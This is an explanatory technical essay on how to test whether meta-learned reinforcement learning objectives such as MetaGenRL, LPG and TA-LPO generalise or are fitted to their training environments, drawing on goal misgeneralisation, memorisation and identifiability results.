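# Testing whether a self-discovered learning objective is general or fitted to its environments

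## What it means for a learning system to discover its own objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects more reward. The agent adjusts its parameters to optimise a formula called its learning objective. Researchers have traditionally written these formulas by hand, but since the late 2010s several groups have let a second learning process search for the formula instead. The result is called a discovered objective. Some discovered objectives train agents better than well-known handwritten ones do, at least on the benchmarks the researchers chose. When one scores well, the search may have found something useful about learning in general, or it may have fitted the formula to regularities of the particular environments it ran in.

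### Environment, policy, reward and return

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) uses the game Catch for its first demonstration. The game is small enough to introduce the vocabulary. A pellet appears at a random place in the top row of a 6-by-11 grid and falls one cell per step. The agent controls a paddle in the bottom row and can move it one cell left or right, or leave it where it is. The episode ends when the pellet reaches the bottom. The agent receives a reward only then, 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss.

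The grid, the rules of motion and the reward together make up the environment. The agent's policy is the function that turns each situation into probabilities over the three moves, nowadays usually a neural network with parameters $\phi$. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a catch ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

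The agent should end up with the $\phi$ that gives the highest expected return. But it cannot differentiate the game, so it cannot compute the gradient of the return directly, and every algorithm needs a substitute objective that it can differentiate. REINFORCE, for example, multiplies the log-probability of each action by the rewards that came after it, and so makes well-rewarded actions more likely. As Xu and colleagues point out, modern algorithms differ mainly in their choice of objective, which makes the objective an attractive thing to learn.

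### Two loops and a meta-gradient

Discovery wraps a second loop around the first. In the inner loop an agent acts, computes the objective on its experience and updates $\phi$. In the outer loop a meta-learner adjusts the parameters of the objective, $\alpha$, so that agents which train on it earn more return. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the outer problem, which for a discovered objective comes to

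$$\max_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)} \left[ J_e\big(\phi_K(\alpha)\big) \right]$$

where $e$ is an environment from the training set, $\phi_K(\alpha)$ is the policy after $K$ updates with the objective, and $J_e$ is that policy's expected return in $e$. The average runs over the training environments and nothing else. An objective that exploits a quirk of those environments can therefore score just as well as one that would work anywhere, and nothing in the formula favours the second.

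One way to improve $\alpha$ is evolutionary search, which trains agents with many variants of $\alpha$ and moves towards the variants whose agents did best. This takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to use the meta-gradient. Because the inner updates are differentiable, the chain rule can carry this gradient from the improved policy back through the update to $\alpha$. Differentiating through an agent's whole training is rarely feasible, so most methods differentiate through only one or a few updates. Beck and colleagues note that this gives a biased estimate of performance at the end of training, though it often helps in practice.

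### MetaGenRL step by step

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) presents MetaGenRL, a clear example because it is designed to produce objectives for use in other environments. MetaGenRL normally runs 20 agents, spread evenly over the training environments, which are simulated control tasks such as a running robot and a lunar lander. Each agent has its own policy $\pi_\phi$, its own store of past experience and its own critic $Q_\theta$, a network that estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. All the agents share one neural loss, $L_\alpha$.

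A small recurrent network computes the loss. It reads a stretch of experience backwards, so it processes the consequences of an action before the action itself. At each step its inputs are the reward, the action the agent took, the action the current policy would take, the time within the episode, and the critic's estimates for the current and next states. It does not receive the state of the environment. It outputs one number per step, and the loss is the sum of these numbers. The network also averages over the components of an action, so the same loss works for robots with different numbers of joints.

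Meta-training repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what happened.
2. The critic moves its estimate $Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, \pi_\phi(s_{t+1}))$, a standard handwritten rule.
3. The policy takes a step down the learned loss: $\phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\alpha$.
4. The meta-learner computes how the critic's estimate for the updated policy would change with $\alpha$, which is $\nabla_\alpha Q_\theta(s_t, \pi_{\phi'}(s_t))$.
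5. It sums these gradients over all the agents and moves $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the estimates.

The fourth step is the meta-gradient. Written out, it is

$$\nabla_\alpha Q_\theta = \frac{\partial Q_\theta}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi_{\phi'}}{\partial \phi'} \cdot \frac{\partial \phi'}{\partial \alpha}, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi'}{\partial \alpha} = -\nabla_\alpha \nabla_\phi L_\alpha$$

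The first two factors give the direction the new policy should have moved. The last factor gives how much a slightly different loss would have changed the move it made.

As a toy example, suppose the policy is a single number $\phi$, which is also the action, that every agent starts at 0, and that the return is $-(\phi - 3)^2$, which is highest at 3. Let the loss be $L_\alpha = -\alpha\phi$, so that one update gives $\phi' = \phi + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent moves to 1. The derivative of the return with respect to $\alpha$ is then $-2(1 - 3) = 4$, so the meta-learner raises $\alpha$ until it reaches 3. Every new agent then reaches the best action in a single step. But the meta-learner has found only the number 3, so in an environment whose best action is −3, the same loss pushes agents the wrong way.

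MetaGenRL has some protection against overfitting to its training environments. Its learned loss responds to rewards and value estimates, and has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic. The loss can influence the policy only through updates and cannot write a solution into it directly. Kirsch and colleagues argue that this separation makes overfitting difficult. Their argument seems right but incomplete, because 15,000 parameters are plenty to encode the typical size of rewards or the part of an episode in which they tend to arrive, and the loss takes both reward and time as inputs. From here on, "environment structure" means regularities of this kind, along with things like episode length.

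After meta-training, Kirsch and colleagues run what they call meta-testing. They fix $\alpha$ and put a new agent, with a random policy and no stored experience, in a new environment. The agent learns only by the third step of the cycle, except that its value estimates still come from the handwritten rule. In one such test, a loss meta-trained on the running robot and the lunar lander trained a one-legged hopper better than PPO, a widely used handwritten algorithm.

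### Four things that go by the name of discovery

The word also covers systems that differ from MetaGenRL in what the outer loop produces, and so in what there is to freeze.

Learned internal rewards are an old idea: Kirsch and colleagues cite work on them from as early as 1991. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set the design of rewards in an evolutionary frame and defined what would make a reward optimal. Take a fitness function, which measures how well an agent really does, and a distribution of environments. The optimal reward is the one whose pursuit leaves agents with the highest expected fitness:

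$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)} \left[ F(\text{life of an agent that learns from } R \text{ in } e) \right]$$

Singh and colleagues searched the space of rewards exhaustively. According to the summary in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), the reward they found could differ from the one the fitness function suggests and still be advantageous. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) ties the problem to bounded agents. An agent with limits can benefit from a reward that would not help a perfect planner. In Catch, for example, a small bonus for keeping the paddle under the falling pellet would help a learner that otherwise gets no feedback until the last step. Later work replaced exhaustive search with gradients. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) traces this work from a 2010 method,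 which worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead, to a 2018 method for agents without a model of their environment.

When a system learns its reward, people normally still write the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. A learned loss such as $L_\alpha$ replaces more of what people write by hand, because it also determines how a given reward changes the policy. Kirsch and colleagues make this comparison and treat the learned reward as the narrower case.

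In a learned update rule, the network may output a target instead of a loss. Xu and colleagues used targets, which are numbers that the agent's predictions and policy then move towards. They reasoned that an update towards a target is less likely to diverge than one down an arbitrary learned loss, and the loss version did poorly on eight Atari games. However, they learned the objective during a single training run, with no chance to start again after a collapse, so this result doesn't show how well MetaGenRL works. DiscoRL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, also learns targets. Learned optimisers are a borderline case, since they reshape the gradient of an objective that somebody else has written.

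*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) differs from the other methods in this section. It trains a recurrent network whose inputs at each step include the current state and the latest action, reward and end-of-episode signal. The network keeps its internal memory across several episodes in the same environment and loses it when a new environment begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to maximise reward over the whole series of episodes, so the network does best if it explores early and later exploits what it has found. After training, the weights stay fixed and all further adaptation happens in the memory.

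RL² learns to learn, but it has no separate objective that could be given to a new agent. Its learning procedure is stored in the same weights as its policy, so resetting the weights would erase both. A test that freezes an objective and trains new agents with it therefore applies to learned rewards, losses and update rules, while RL² can only serve as a comparison. Kirsch and colleagues think RL² overfits because its learning procedure and policy are combined, and in their experiments it failed completely on an environment it had not trained on.

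### Who sets the goal

In all of these systems, people decide what counts as success. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that in artificial intelligence research the engineer usually provides the reward function, whereas animals' motivation ultimately comes from evolution. A discovery system still uses the engineer's reward, but at an outer level, to evaluate the inner objective instead of training the agent directly. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines an inner reward as aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness. The analogous question for a discovered objective is whether optimising it raises return, which people defined beforehand.

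Researchers also fix many other parts of the system. In MetaGenRL, they chose the training environments, the inputs to the loss and the rule that trains the critic. Beck and colleagues say that meta-learning still requires human effort, but shifts it from writing algorithms to building training environments and choosing what form the learned part may take. "Self-discovered" therefore accurately describes only the inner objective. The shift also matters for testing, because an objective can become fitted to the environments people choose in ways nobody intended.

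### Discovery inside a single task

A discovered objective can work well without any claim that it is general. Xu and colleagues' system, FRODO, learns its objective online, during one agent's single run in one environment. A network produces targets, and the agent makes five updates towards them. A handwritten outer loss then scores the updated agent on new experience, and the meta-gradient adjusts the network.

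The Catch experiment deliberately limited the inner update to three steps of play at a time, too few to connect most moves with a catch, while the outer loss used the full return. FRODO still reached perfect play, which required it to discover bootstrapping, or using a prediction about later events in place of the events themselves. Bootstrapping is a general idea that people once had to invent, but the experiment shows only that this network learned to do it in Catch.

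A second demonstration is harder to interpret. The agent had to predict rewards on a short chain of states where the reward at one end switched every 960 steps, and FRODO recovered faster than the standard method after each switch. The experiment does not show whether FRODO learned to cope with changing rewards in general or only with this particular pattern of switches.

The researchers ran FRODO separately on each of 57 Atari games. Its median score rose slowly at first but eventually passed that of the same agent without discovery. In the eight games they analysed more closely, the learned target drifted during training and differed from game to game. It stayed close to the handwritten target only in Pong. The runs therefore produced no single objective to use in other environments, and Xu and colleagues present freedom from a "one-size-fits-all" objective as an advantage.

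Freezing a late snapshot of the objective would not necessarily help either, because an objective can suit the agent it developed alongside and still train new agents poorly. When Kirsch and colleagues kept meta-training on the lunar lander after their agents had mostly converged, the learned loss got worse at training new agents. They suspect that it had lost what agents need early in training.

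Testing a discovered objective on a new task from the same family only partly checks whether it is general. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) follows the common convention that all tasks in a distribution share the same kind of observations and the same episode length. Under that convention, an objective that depends on episode length would still pass the test. A claim of generality requires showing that the frozen objective trains new agents well in environments without the regularities it could have been fitted to.

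## Stating the claim and the rival explanations

Kirsch and colleagues write that MetaGenRL can generalise to environments "entirely different" from those it trained on. This claim is hard to refute as worded, because if a learned loss fails in some environment, a defender can always answer that the environment was too unusual or that the agent needed more time.

### A claim that can fail

A claim is testable once it specifies the objective, the class of environments, the algorithm to beat and the amount of training. For MetaGenRL, the claim could be that the losses it finds on the running robot and the lunar lander, when kept fixed, train new agents to a higher mean return than PPO within one million steps on simulated control tasks that weren't used to find those losses.

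This claim holds on the one-legged hopper, where Kirsch and colleagues report a mean return of 2,363, against 1,894 for PPO. But it would be false if the comparison were with DDPG, the handwritten algorithm that MetaGenRL extends, which reached 2,718. The class of environments matters just as much. When the researchers found losses on the running robot and the hopper instead and tested them on the lunar lander, the mean return was 18, compared with 187 for PPO. A broader claim that the method beats PPO on "simulated control tasks" would have to include that result.

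These figures average over six discovery runs, with two new agents for each, so they describe what the method typically finds. A claim about one loss requires that loss's own scores. A researcher who picks the best of the six losses after seeing the test scores has used the test environment to select it.

The training budget can also decide the outcome. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) present TA-LPO, an objective they learned using only a simplified Space Invaders. It beat PPO on a wide range of other tasks, but often overtook it only towards the end of training. With half the budget, PPO might well have won some of those comparisons.

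### Two rules with the same training score

Even a precise claim that survives its test has a rival explanation, and a small example shows why. Suppose an agent presses left or right at each of 12 steps, numbered 0 to 11, and its policy stores a separate probability for each step. Only the press at step 2 matters. Pressing right there earns a reward of 1, which arrives three steps later, at step 5. Two learning rules both change the policy by

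$$\Delta\phi \propto \sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and differ only in the credit $c_t$ that they give to each press:

- Rule A credits all later reward: $c_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$
- Rule B credits only the reward three steps later: $c_t = r_{t+3}$

In the training environments, the delay is always three steps. Whenever the reward arrives, rule A credits all five presses from step 0 to step 4. Four of these presses did not affect the reward, but they get the same credit whether they were left or right, so their updates average out over many episodes. The press at step 2 gets credit only when it was right, so the probability of pressing right there climbs towards 1. Rule B credits only the step 2 press. Agents reach a perfect score under either rule.

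If the delay is eight steps instead, the reward arrives at step 10. Rule A still credits the press at step 2 when it was right, along with nine irrelevant presses. Rule B credits the press at step 2 with the reward at step 5, which is now always zero, and credits the reward at step 10 to the press at step 7, which did nothing. Under rule B, an agent that starts by pressing at random keeps earning half the available reward, however long it trains.

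A meta-learner could even select rule B over rule A. If the policy were a neural network, an update for one step would disturb the probabilities at other steps, so rule A's irrelevant credit would add noise that rule B avoids. Agents trained with rule B would then learn faster in the training environments, and the outer loop selects for faster learning there.

There are also rules in between. One that credits any reward within five steps would pass a test with a delay of four and fail at eight. A claim that a rule "handles delayed reward" therefore needs a range of delays attached to it. (A tester can also build in the three-step delay on purpose, as a planted shortcut, to check that the test catches rules like B.)

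### How environment structure gets in

An objective can absorb regularities other than delay. Its inputs and form largely determine which ones, so a reader can check what in the design would prevent the objective from absorbing each one.

An objective that receives the agent's observations can directly store a solution, such as pushing right when the picture looks a certain way. Withholding observations prevents this. MetaGenRL's loss does not receive them, and neither does Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an update rule from 2020 on which Jackson and colleagues build. LPG's inputs are the reward, the end-of-episode signal, the discount factor, the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, and the agent's own predictions for the current and next states. But LPG learns what those predictions should mean, so in principle they can carry a summary of the observation. Withholding observations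 also has a drawback, since Kirsch and colleagues suggest that a loss with access to the environment might learn curiosity-driven or model-based algorithms, which theirs cannot.

The time step is harder to keep out. An objective that receives it can learn, say, that the first 50 steps of an episode rarely matter. But a recurrent network can learn to count steps, which may be why MetaGenRL still worked well at test time without this input.

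An objective that can count steps can also learn the episode length. MetaGenRL's loss processes experience backwards, so it could learn how far from the end reward tends to arrive, and what it learned would be wrong for longer episodes. Varying the episode length during discovery makes such a count unreliable. Using short windows of experience prevents it more firmly. LPG updates agents from 20 steps at a time, and a network that resets on each window cannot count to 500, although it then depends on the agent's predictions for any reward beyond the window. Neither group tested separately whether objectives exploit episode length in this way, so the argument that they could rests on the design of the networks.

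Reward scale can cause problems in both loops. In the inner loop, a network trained on rewards between −1 and 1 during discovery may respond badly to rewards of 100, even though multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their typical size would prevent most of this. In the outer loop, an environment with large returns can dominate the average, so the objective fits that environment first. Jackson and colleagues avoid this by trying two variants of the objective on the same task and recording only which did better. However, this doesn't change the rewards that LPG receives, so the inner-loop problem remains.

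An objective can also be fitted to the length of an agent's training. Policies usually need to act fairly randomly at first, in order to explore, and more decisively later. Jackson and colleagues found that LPG reduces this randomness at the same pace however long training lasts. They had varied the length during discovery, but LPG had no input for how much time was left, so it could only learn a compromise between the paces that suit different lengths. A pace slow enough for long training makes agents perform worse in short training.

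To fix this, they also gave the rule $n/N$, the fraction of training already used, and $\log N$, where $N$ is the total number of steps. The new version, TA-LPG, reached a higher final return than LPG on held-out grid worlds at every training length they tried. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached its maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. Adding a handwritten learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference.

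The search method also mattered. With the same two inputs, evolution strategies, which score a variant by the agent's return at the end of training, produced consistent adaptation to training length, but meta-gradients through a short window of updates did not. So the inputs alone are not enough to remove the problem, and a tester should still try training lengths outside the range that discovery covered.

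### Separation and symmetry

A learning rule has the most room to fit its training environments when it shares its weights with the policy, as in RL². *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag et al., 2021) illustrates this with two-armed bandits, which are choices between two levers with unknown payouts. Suppose the first lever pays much more in all the training environments. An RL²-type network then learns to pull the first lever immediately, whatever rewards it receives. This is the best possible behaviour in those environments, but it involves no learning from reward. REINFORCE cannot do this, because its formula does not distinguish between the levers before rewards arrive.

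The researchers trace the difference to symmetries in backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. Backpropagation changes the weight from input $a$ to unit $b$ by

$$\Delta w_{ab} = -\eta \, x_a \delta_b$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x_a$ the input's activity and $\delta_b$ the error signal at the unit. The same formula applies to every weight, so it works for networks of any size. Renumbering the inputs or actions also makes no difference to learning on average, provided that the starting weights all come from the same random distribution.

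A learned loss inherits these properties only if it also treats all actions alike. MetaGenRL's loss does this by averaging over the components of an action, and LPG does it by receiving the probability of the chosen action but not which action it was.

To test whether the symmetries matter, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues built them into an RL²-type system. Their system, SymLA, replaces each weight with a small recurrent network. These networks share the same parameters and learn by passing messages to one another. On three classic control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, SymLA and the ordinary network performed similarly. When the researchers shuffled the order of the observations and actions, SymLA still performed well, but the ordinary network failed.

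In a grid world where a heart gave +1 and a trap −1, the ordinary network went for the hearts from the first episode, while SymLA scored near zero at first and had to learn which object was good. The ordinary network looked better by score there. When the researchers swapped the two rewards, the ordinary network kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned the new rewards.

In a further test, SymLA's learning procedure transferred from a grid world to the pole-balancing task, but the ordinary network's did not. For the transfer to work, the researchers also had to scramble the grid world's observations with random projections during training so that they would resemble the continuous readings of the pole-balancing task.

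Symmetry prevents fitting to particular inputs and actions, but it doesn't prevent fitting to delay. Rule B treats left and right alike, so it would pass every shuffling test. Symmetric systems can also specialise in other ways. When the researchers trained SymLA only on two-armed bandits, it found a more specialised solution that generalised poorly to bandits with more arms.

More varied training can also push a system with shared weights towards real learning, but it can take a lot of variety. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained RL² on two games with program-generated levels. It needed as many as 10,000 training levels before its scores on new levels caught up with those on the training levels. With the 200 or 500 levels that the benchmark's designers recommend, the agents overfitted strongly. The new levels came from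 the same game, which is a much easier test than a different game.

### Memorisation

The bandit that never learns is an example of a general problem. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied it in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers. A meta-learned model receives a small training set $\mathcal{D}$ for a new task, then a test input $x^*$, and makes a prediction $\hat{y}^*$. With $\omega$ for the meta-learned weights, complete memorisation means

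$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \omega) = 0$$

That is, the model's prediction depends only on the test input and the weights, not on the task's training data, from which the model should be learning.

In one of their experiments, a model had to predict the angle of a rotated object relative to a reference pose, which differed from object to object. For a new object, the model could find the reference pose only from the examples in $\mathcal{D}$. But there were just 50 training objects, so the model could recognise each one and remember its reference pose. Two standard meta-learning methods, MAML and CNP, had mean squared errors of 5.39 and 8.48 on 15 new objects.

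Yin and colleagues then added a penalty on the information stored in the weights that do not adapt to the task, which discourages memorising and encourages the model to use $\mathcal{D}$ instead. The errors fell to 2.26 and 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced CNP's error only to 6.86. The memorising models also had lower training error than the ones that adapted, so, as with the hearts and traps, choosing by training score would have favoured the wrong system.

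Another defence is to choose tasks so that no single model can solve them all without adapting. In image classification, researchers do this by shuffling the labels for each task. Yin and colleagues tested MAML on handwritten characters that kept the same label across training tasks. With 20 classes and one example of each, its accuracy on new characters was 7.8%, where guessing gives 5%. With the penalty, it was 83.3%. For the bandits, the equivalent of shuffling would be to make each lever the better one in half of the training environments.

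For a discovered objective, $\mathcal{D}$ corresponds to the agent's experience. An objective that pushed every agent towards a stored action regardless of reward would show complete memorisation. Rule B, however, uses the reward in every update and is fitted to its environments only in where it reads that reward. Checking that an objective responds to reward would detect complete memorisation but not rule B's fitting.

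### What several environments can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, faces this ambiguity in a cleaner form. Behaviour in one environment always fits many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policies as they were. So does adding terms built from any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state:

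$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along an endless path the added terms cancel between neighbouring steps. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can change the state it starts from.

More environments can narrow the set. If $C_e$ is the set of reward functions that make the behaviour seen in environment $e$ optimal, then behaviour in several environments leaves only their intersection:

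$$C = \bigcap_e C_e$$

If an agent walks down a corridor to a coin at the right-hand end, it may be seeking the coin or the right-hand end. One corridor with the coin at the left-hand end would show which, because the agent would have to choose between them. A thousand more corridors that differed only in wallpaper would not, because the coin would still be at the right-hand end. The number of environments therefore matters less than whether the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in them.

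New environments cannot remove all of the ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recount a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016. Representational unidentifiability comes from changes to the reward function, such as rescaling, that preserve how policies compare, so new environments do not help. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions agree about the situations observed so far but would disagree about others, so the right new environment helps distinguish them. The all-zero reward also remains consistent with the agent's behaviour in every environment, unless one assumes that the agent had some reason to prefer what it did.

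The same reasoning applies to discovered objectives if $C_e$ is the set of learning rules that train agents well in $e$. With a delay of three, the set contains both rule A and rule B. A delay of eight removes rule B but keeps a rule that credits any reward within ten steps. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. With plain gradient descent, for example, doubling a loss and halving the learning rate gives exactly the same agents, so it doesn't matter which version the meta-learner found. Ambiguity matters when rules differ only under untested conditions, and no finite set of environments removes all of this ambiguity.

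### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random somewhere reachable. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but appeared to pursue the wrong goal.

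An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often than this estimate, which suggests that the coin had some influence on their behavior.

A further test, in which the researchers made the end wall permeable, separated two descriptions of what the agents had learned. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the critic's values were highest just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had generalised differently from the same training.

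Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. A little variation was not enough in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. Those agents kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

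The CoinRun experiment doesn't test a discovered objective, because people wrote both PPO and the reward. "Move right" is an observer's description of how a trained policy behaves, whereas a researcher can freeze a discovered objective and train another agent with it. Retraining also gives different results in the two cases. A new agent trained with PPO on levels with randomly placed coins learns to collect them, so the fault lay in the old policy and its training levels. But when a new agent trains with rule B in an environment with a delay of eight, it fails again.

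For the same reason, copying a trained policy into a new environment does not test the objective that trained it. Even a perfectly general objective would probably produce agents that run to the right if the coin were at the right end of every training level.

### Training for the worst case

More recent work tries to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing which levels the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts with the usual aim of maximising average return over a fixed set of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a proxy, such as "go to the corner", require different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.02 of the best possible average may well stop at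 such a policy. If the two goals require different behaviour in 90% of levels after training, and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 in each of those levels, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

Their alternative uses regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the policy gets. Training looks for the policy whose expected regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels, $\Lambda$:

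$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi)\Big]$$

If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, and the policy's regret rises sharply. In the main setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.02 under any mixture of levels in the space. In the grid-world experiments, training on a fixed distribution produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the minimax policy.

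The guarantee assumes that there is a way to generate levels that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. If every level available before deployment fits the proxy, the adversary cannot find one that separates the goals.

Rare environments also have little effect on the average when a learning rule is being discovered. If 1% of the training environments have long delays, a meta-learner that maximises the average lowers it by at most 0.01 by choosing rule B. The guarantee is harder to carry over, because it requires a policy that is optimal everywhere, and no learning rule is likely to train agents optimally in every environment within a fixed budget. Even the rule with the smallest worst-case regret might therefore do badly in some environments.

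### Two ways to misread a transfer result

A fitted objective can pass a transfer test if the new environment shares the regularity it depends on. Rule B would train agents perfectly in a game with entirely different pictures and controls, as long as reward still came three steps after the action. Yin and colleagues make the related point that a model that memorises can still do well on tasks similar to its training tasks.

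MetaGenRL's success on the hopper could be explained this way. One of the training environments, the running robot, uses the same physics simulator as the hopper, so the loss may be fitted to something the two tasks share. Losses discovered on the two robots did poorly on the lunar lander, which comes from a different collection of tasks, but its novelty may not be the reason. Kirsch and colleagues also discovered losses on four environments that included the lander, and these did poorly on it too, with a mean return of −71. Perhaps MetaGenRL's losses don't suit the lander, or perhaps something in the set-up was wrong for it.

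That last possibility leads to the opposite mistake of rejecting a general objective because the settings around it were bad. An objective's results also depend on the learning rate, the network, the amount of experience per update and the training budget. When Jackson and colleagues moved TA-LPO from simplified Atari games to simulated robots, they also switched to settings chosen for the robots, with 50 million steps of training instead of 10 million and stretches of 5 steps of experience instead of 128. If the robots had failed under the old settings, the researchers could not have said whether the objective or the settings were to blame. On the lunar lander, some agents that trained with a MetaGenRL loss got stuck for a while before they reached the best policy, and they would have been counted as failures if the training budget had been smaller.

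With a delay of eight, agents trained with rule A could fail just as those trained with rule B do. Rule A then credits nine irrelevant presses instead of four, which makes a neural network's updates noisier, so a learning rate that worked in training might be too high. Lowering the learning rate would fix this, but rule B would fail at any learning rate.

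## Choosing the training and held-out environments

A fitted objective can pass any test that shares the regularity it relies on, so the meaning of a good score depends on the environments. A tester has to choose them before seeing any scores.

### A scale of distance

Researchers have used "new environment" to mean very different things. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced LPG and compared earlier methods by how far their test environments were from their training environments. RL² was tested on 3D mazes similar to its training mazes. EPG and ML³, which learn losses, were tested on robot tasks similar to the ones they trained on. MetaGenRL was tested on robot tasks it had not trained on, and LPG was trained on toy environments and tested on Atari games. Similarly, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and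 colleagues (2021) evolved loss functions on simple control tasks and grid worlds, and two of these losses generalised well to other tasks of both kinds and to Atari.

From near to far, the possibilities are roughly these:

| What is new in the test | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of one game | RL² on new levels of its training game | The system did not just memorise its training levels |
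| Games in one suite | MetaGenRL on the one-legged hopper | The objective does not depend on one game's rules |
| The suite | LPG on Atari | The objective does not depend on one suite's conventions |
| A named property of the observations, actions, dynamics or rewards | Rule B with a delay of eight steps instead of three | The objective does not depend on that property, within the range tested |

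An objective may still be fitted to features that the held-out environments share with the training environments. New levels of a game keep its rules, its controls and usually its episode length. Games in one suite often share a simulator and an observation format.

A new level, game or suite may not differ from the old ones in the property that matters. For example, the delay between action and reward can be the same in two games from different suites but very different in two levels of one game. A new suite is still a good check for regularities that nobody thought of, because it usually changes many things at once. To test whether the objective depends on a particular property, it is better to change that property directly.

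The agent can change as well as the environment. Oh and colleagues used tables with a separate entry for each state as agents in most of the toy environments, but used a neural network that processed images on Atari.

### Varying one factor at a time

The move to Atari changed the observations, the actions, the length of episodes, the pattern of rewards and the agent's network at once. In games where LPG still trained agents well, none of these changes can have stopped it from working. Its failures are harder to interpret because any of the changes could have caused them. In Yars' Revenge, for example, LPG's agents settled too early on a poor policy.

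Suppose a tester suspects that rule B depends on either the pictures or the delay. Agents reach a perfect score with new pictures and the old delay, but get half the available reward with a delay of eight, whether the pictures are old or new. A tester who only changed both at once would know that rule B had failed but not why, and one who changed only the pictures would think the rule was general. Changing both is still worthwhile, because some rules can handle two changes separately but not together. For example, a rule might cope with long delays and with noisy rewards, but fail when noisy rewards arrive during a long delay.

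LPG's training environments happen to include a small design of this kind. In Oh and colleagues' delayed chains, the agent's first action determines whether it gets 1 or −1 at the end of the episode, and nothing it does in between matters. The chains are up to 30 or up to 50 steps long, with or without random rewards along the way, which makes four combinations. The same four combinations with much longer chains, such as 100 and 200 steps, would make a good held-out test of delay and noise.

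In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied cell labels and rewards separately in ColorGrid, a 9-by-9 grid world. Each cell gives a different reward, and the agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. A hidden permutation relabels the cells, so the agent doesn't see its true position, and its observed position jumps when it moves to a neighbouring cell. Each task combines one permutation with one assignment of rewards. The researchers generated 10,000 training permutations and 10,000 held-out ones, did the same for reward assignments, and could then pair any permutation with any rewards.

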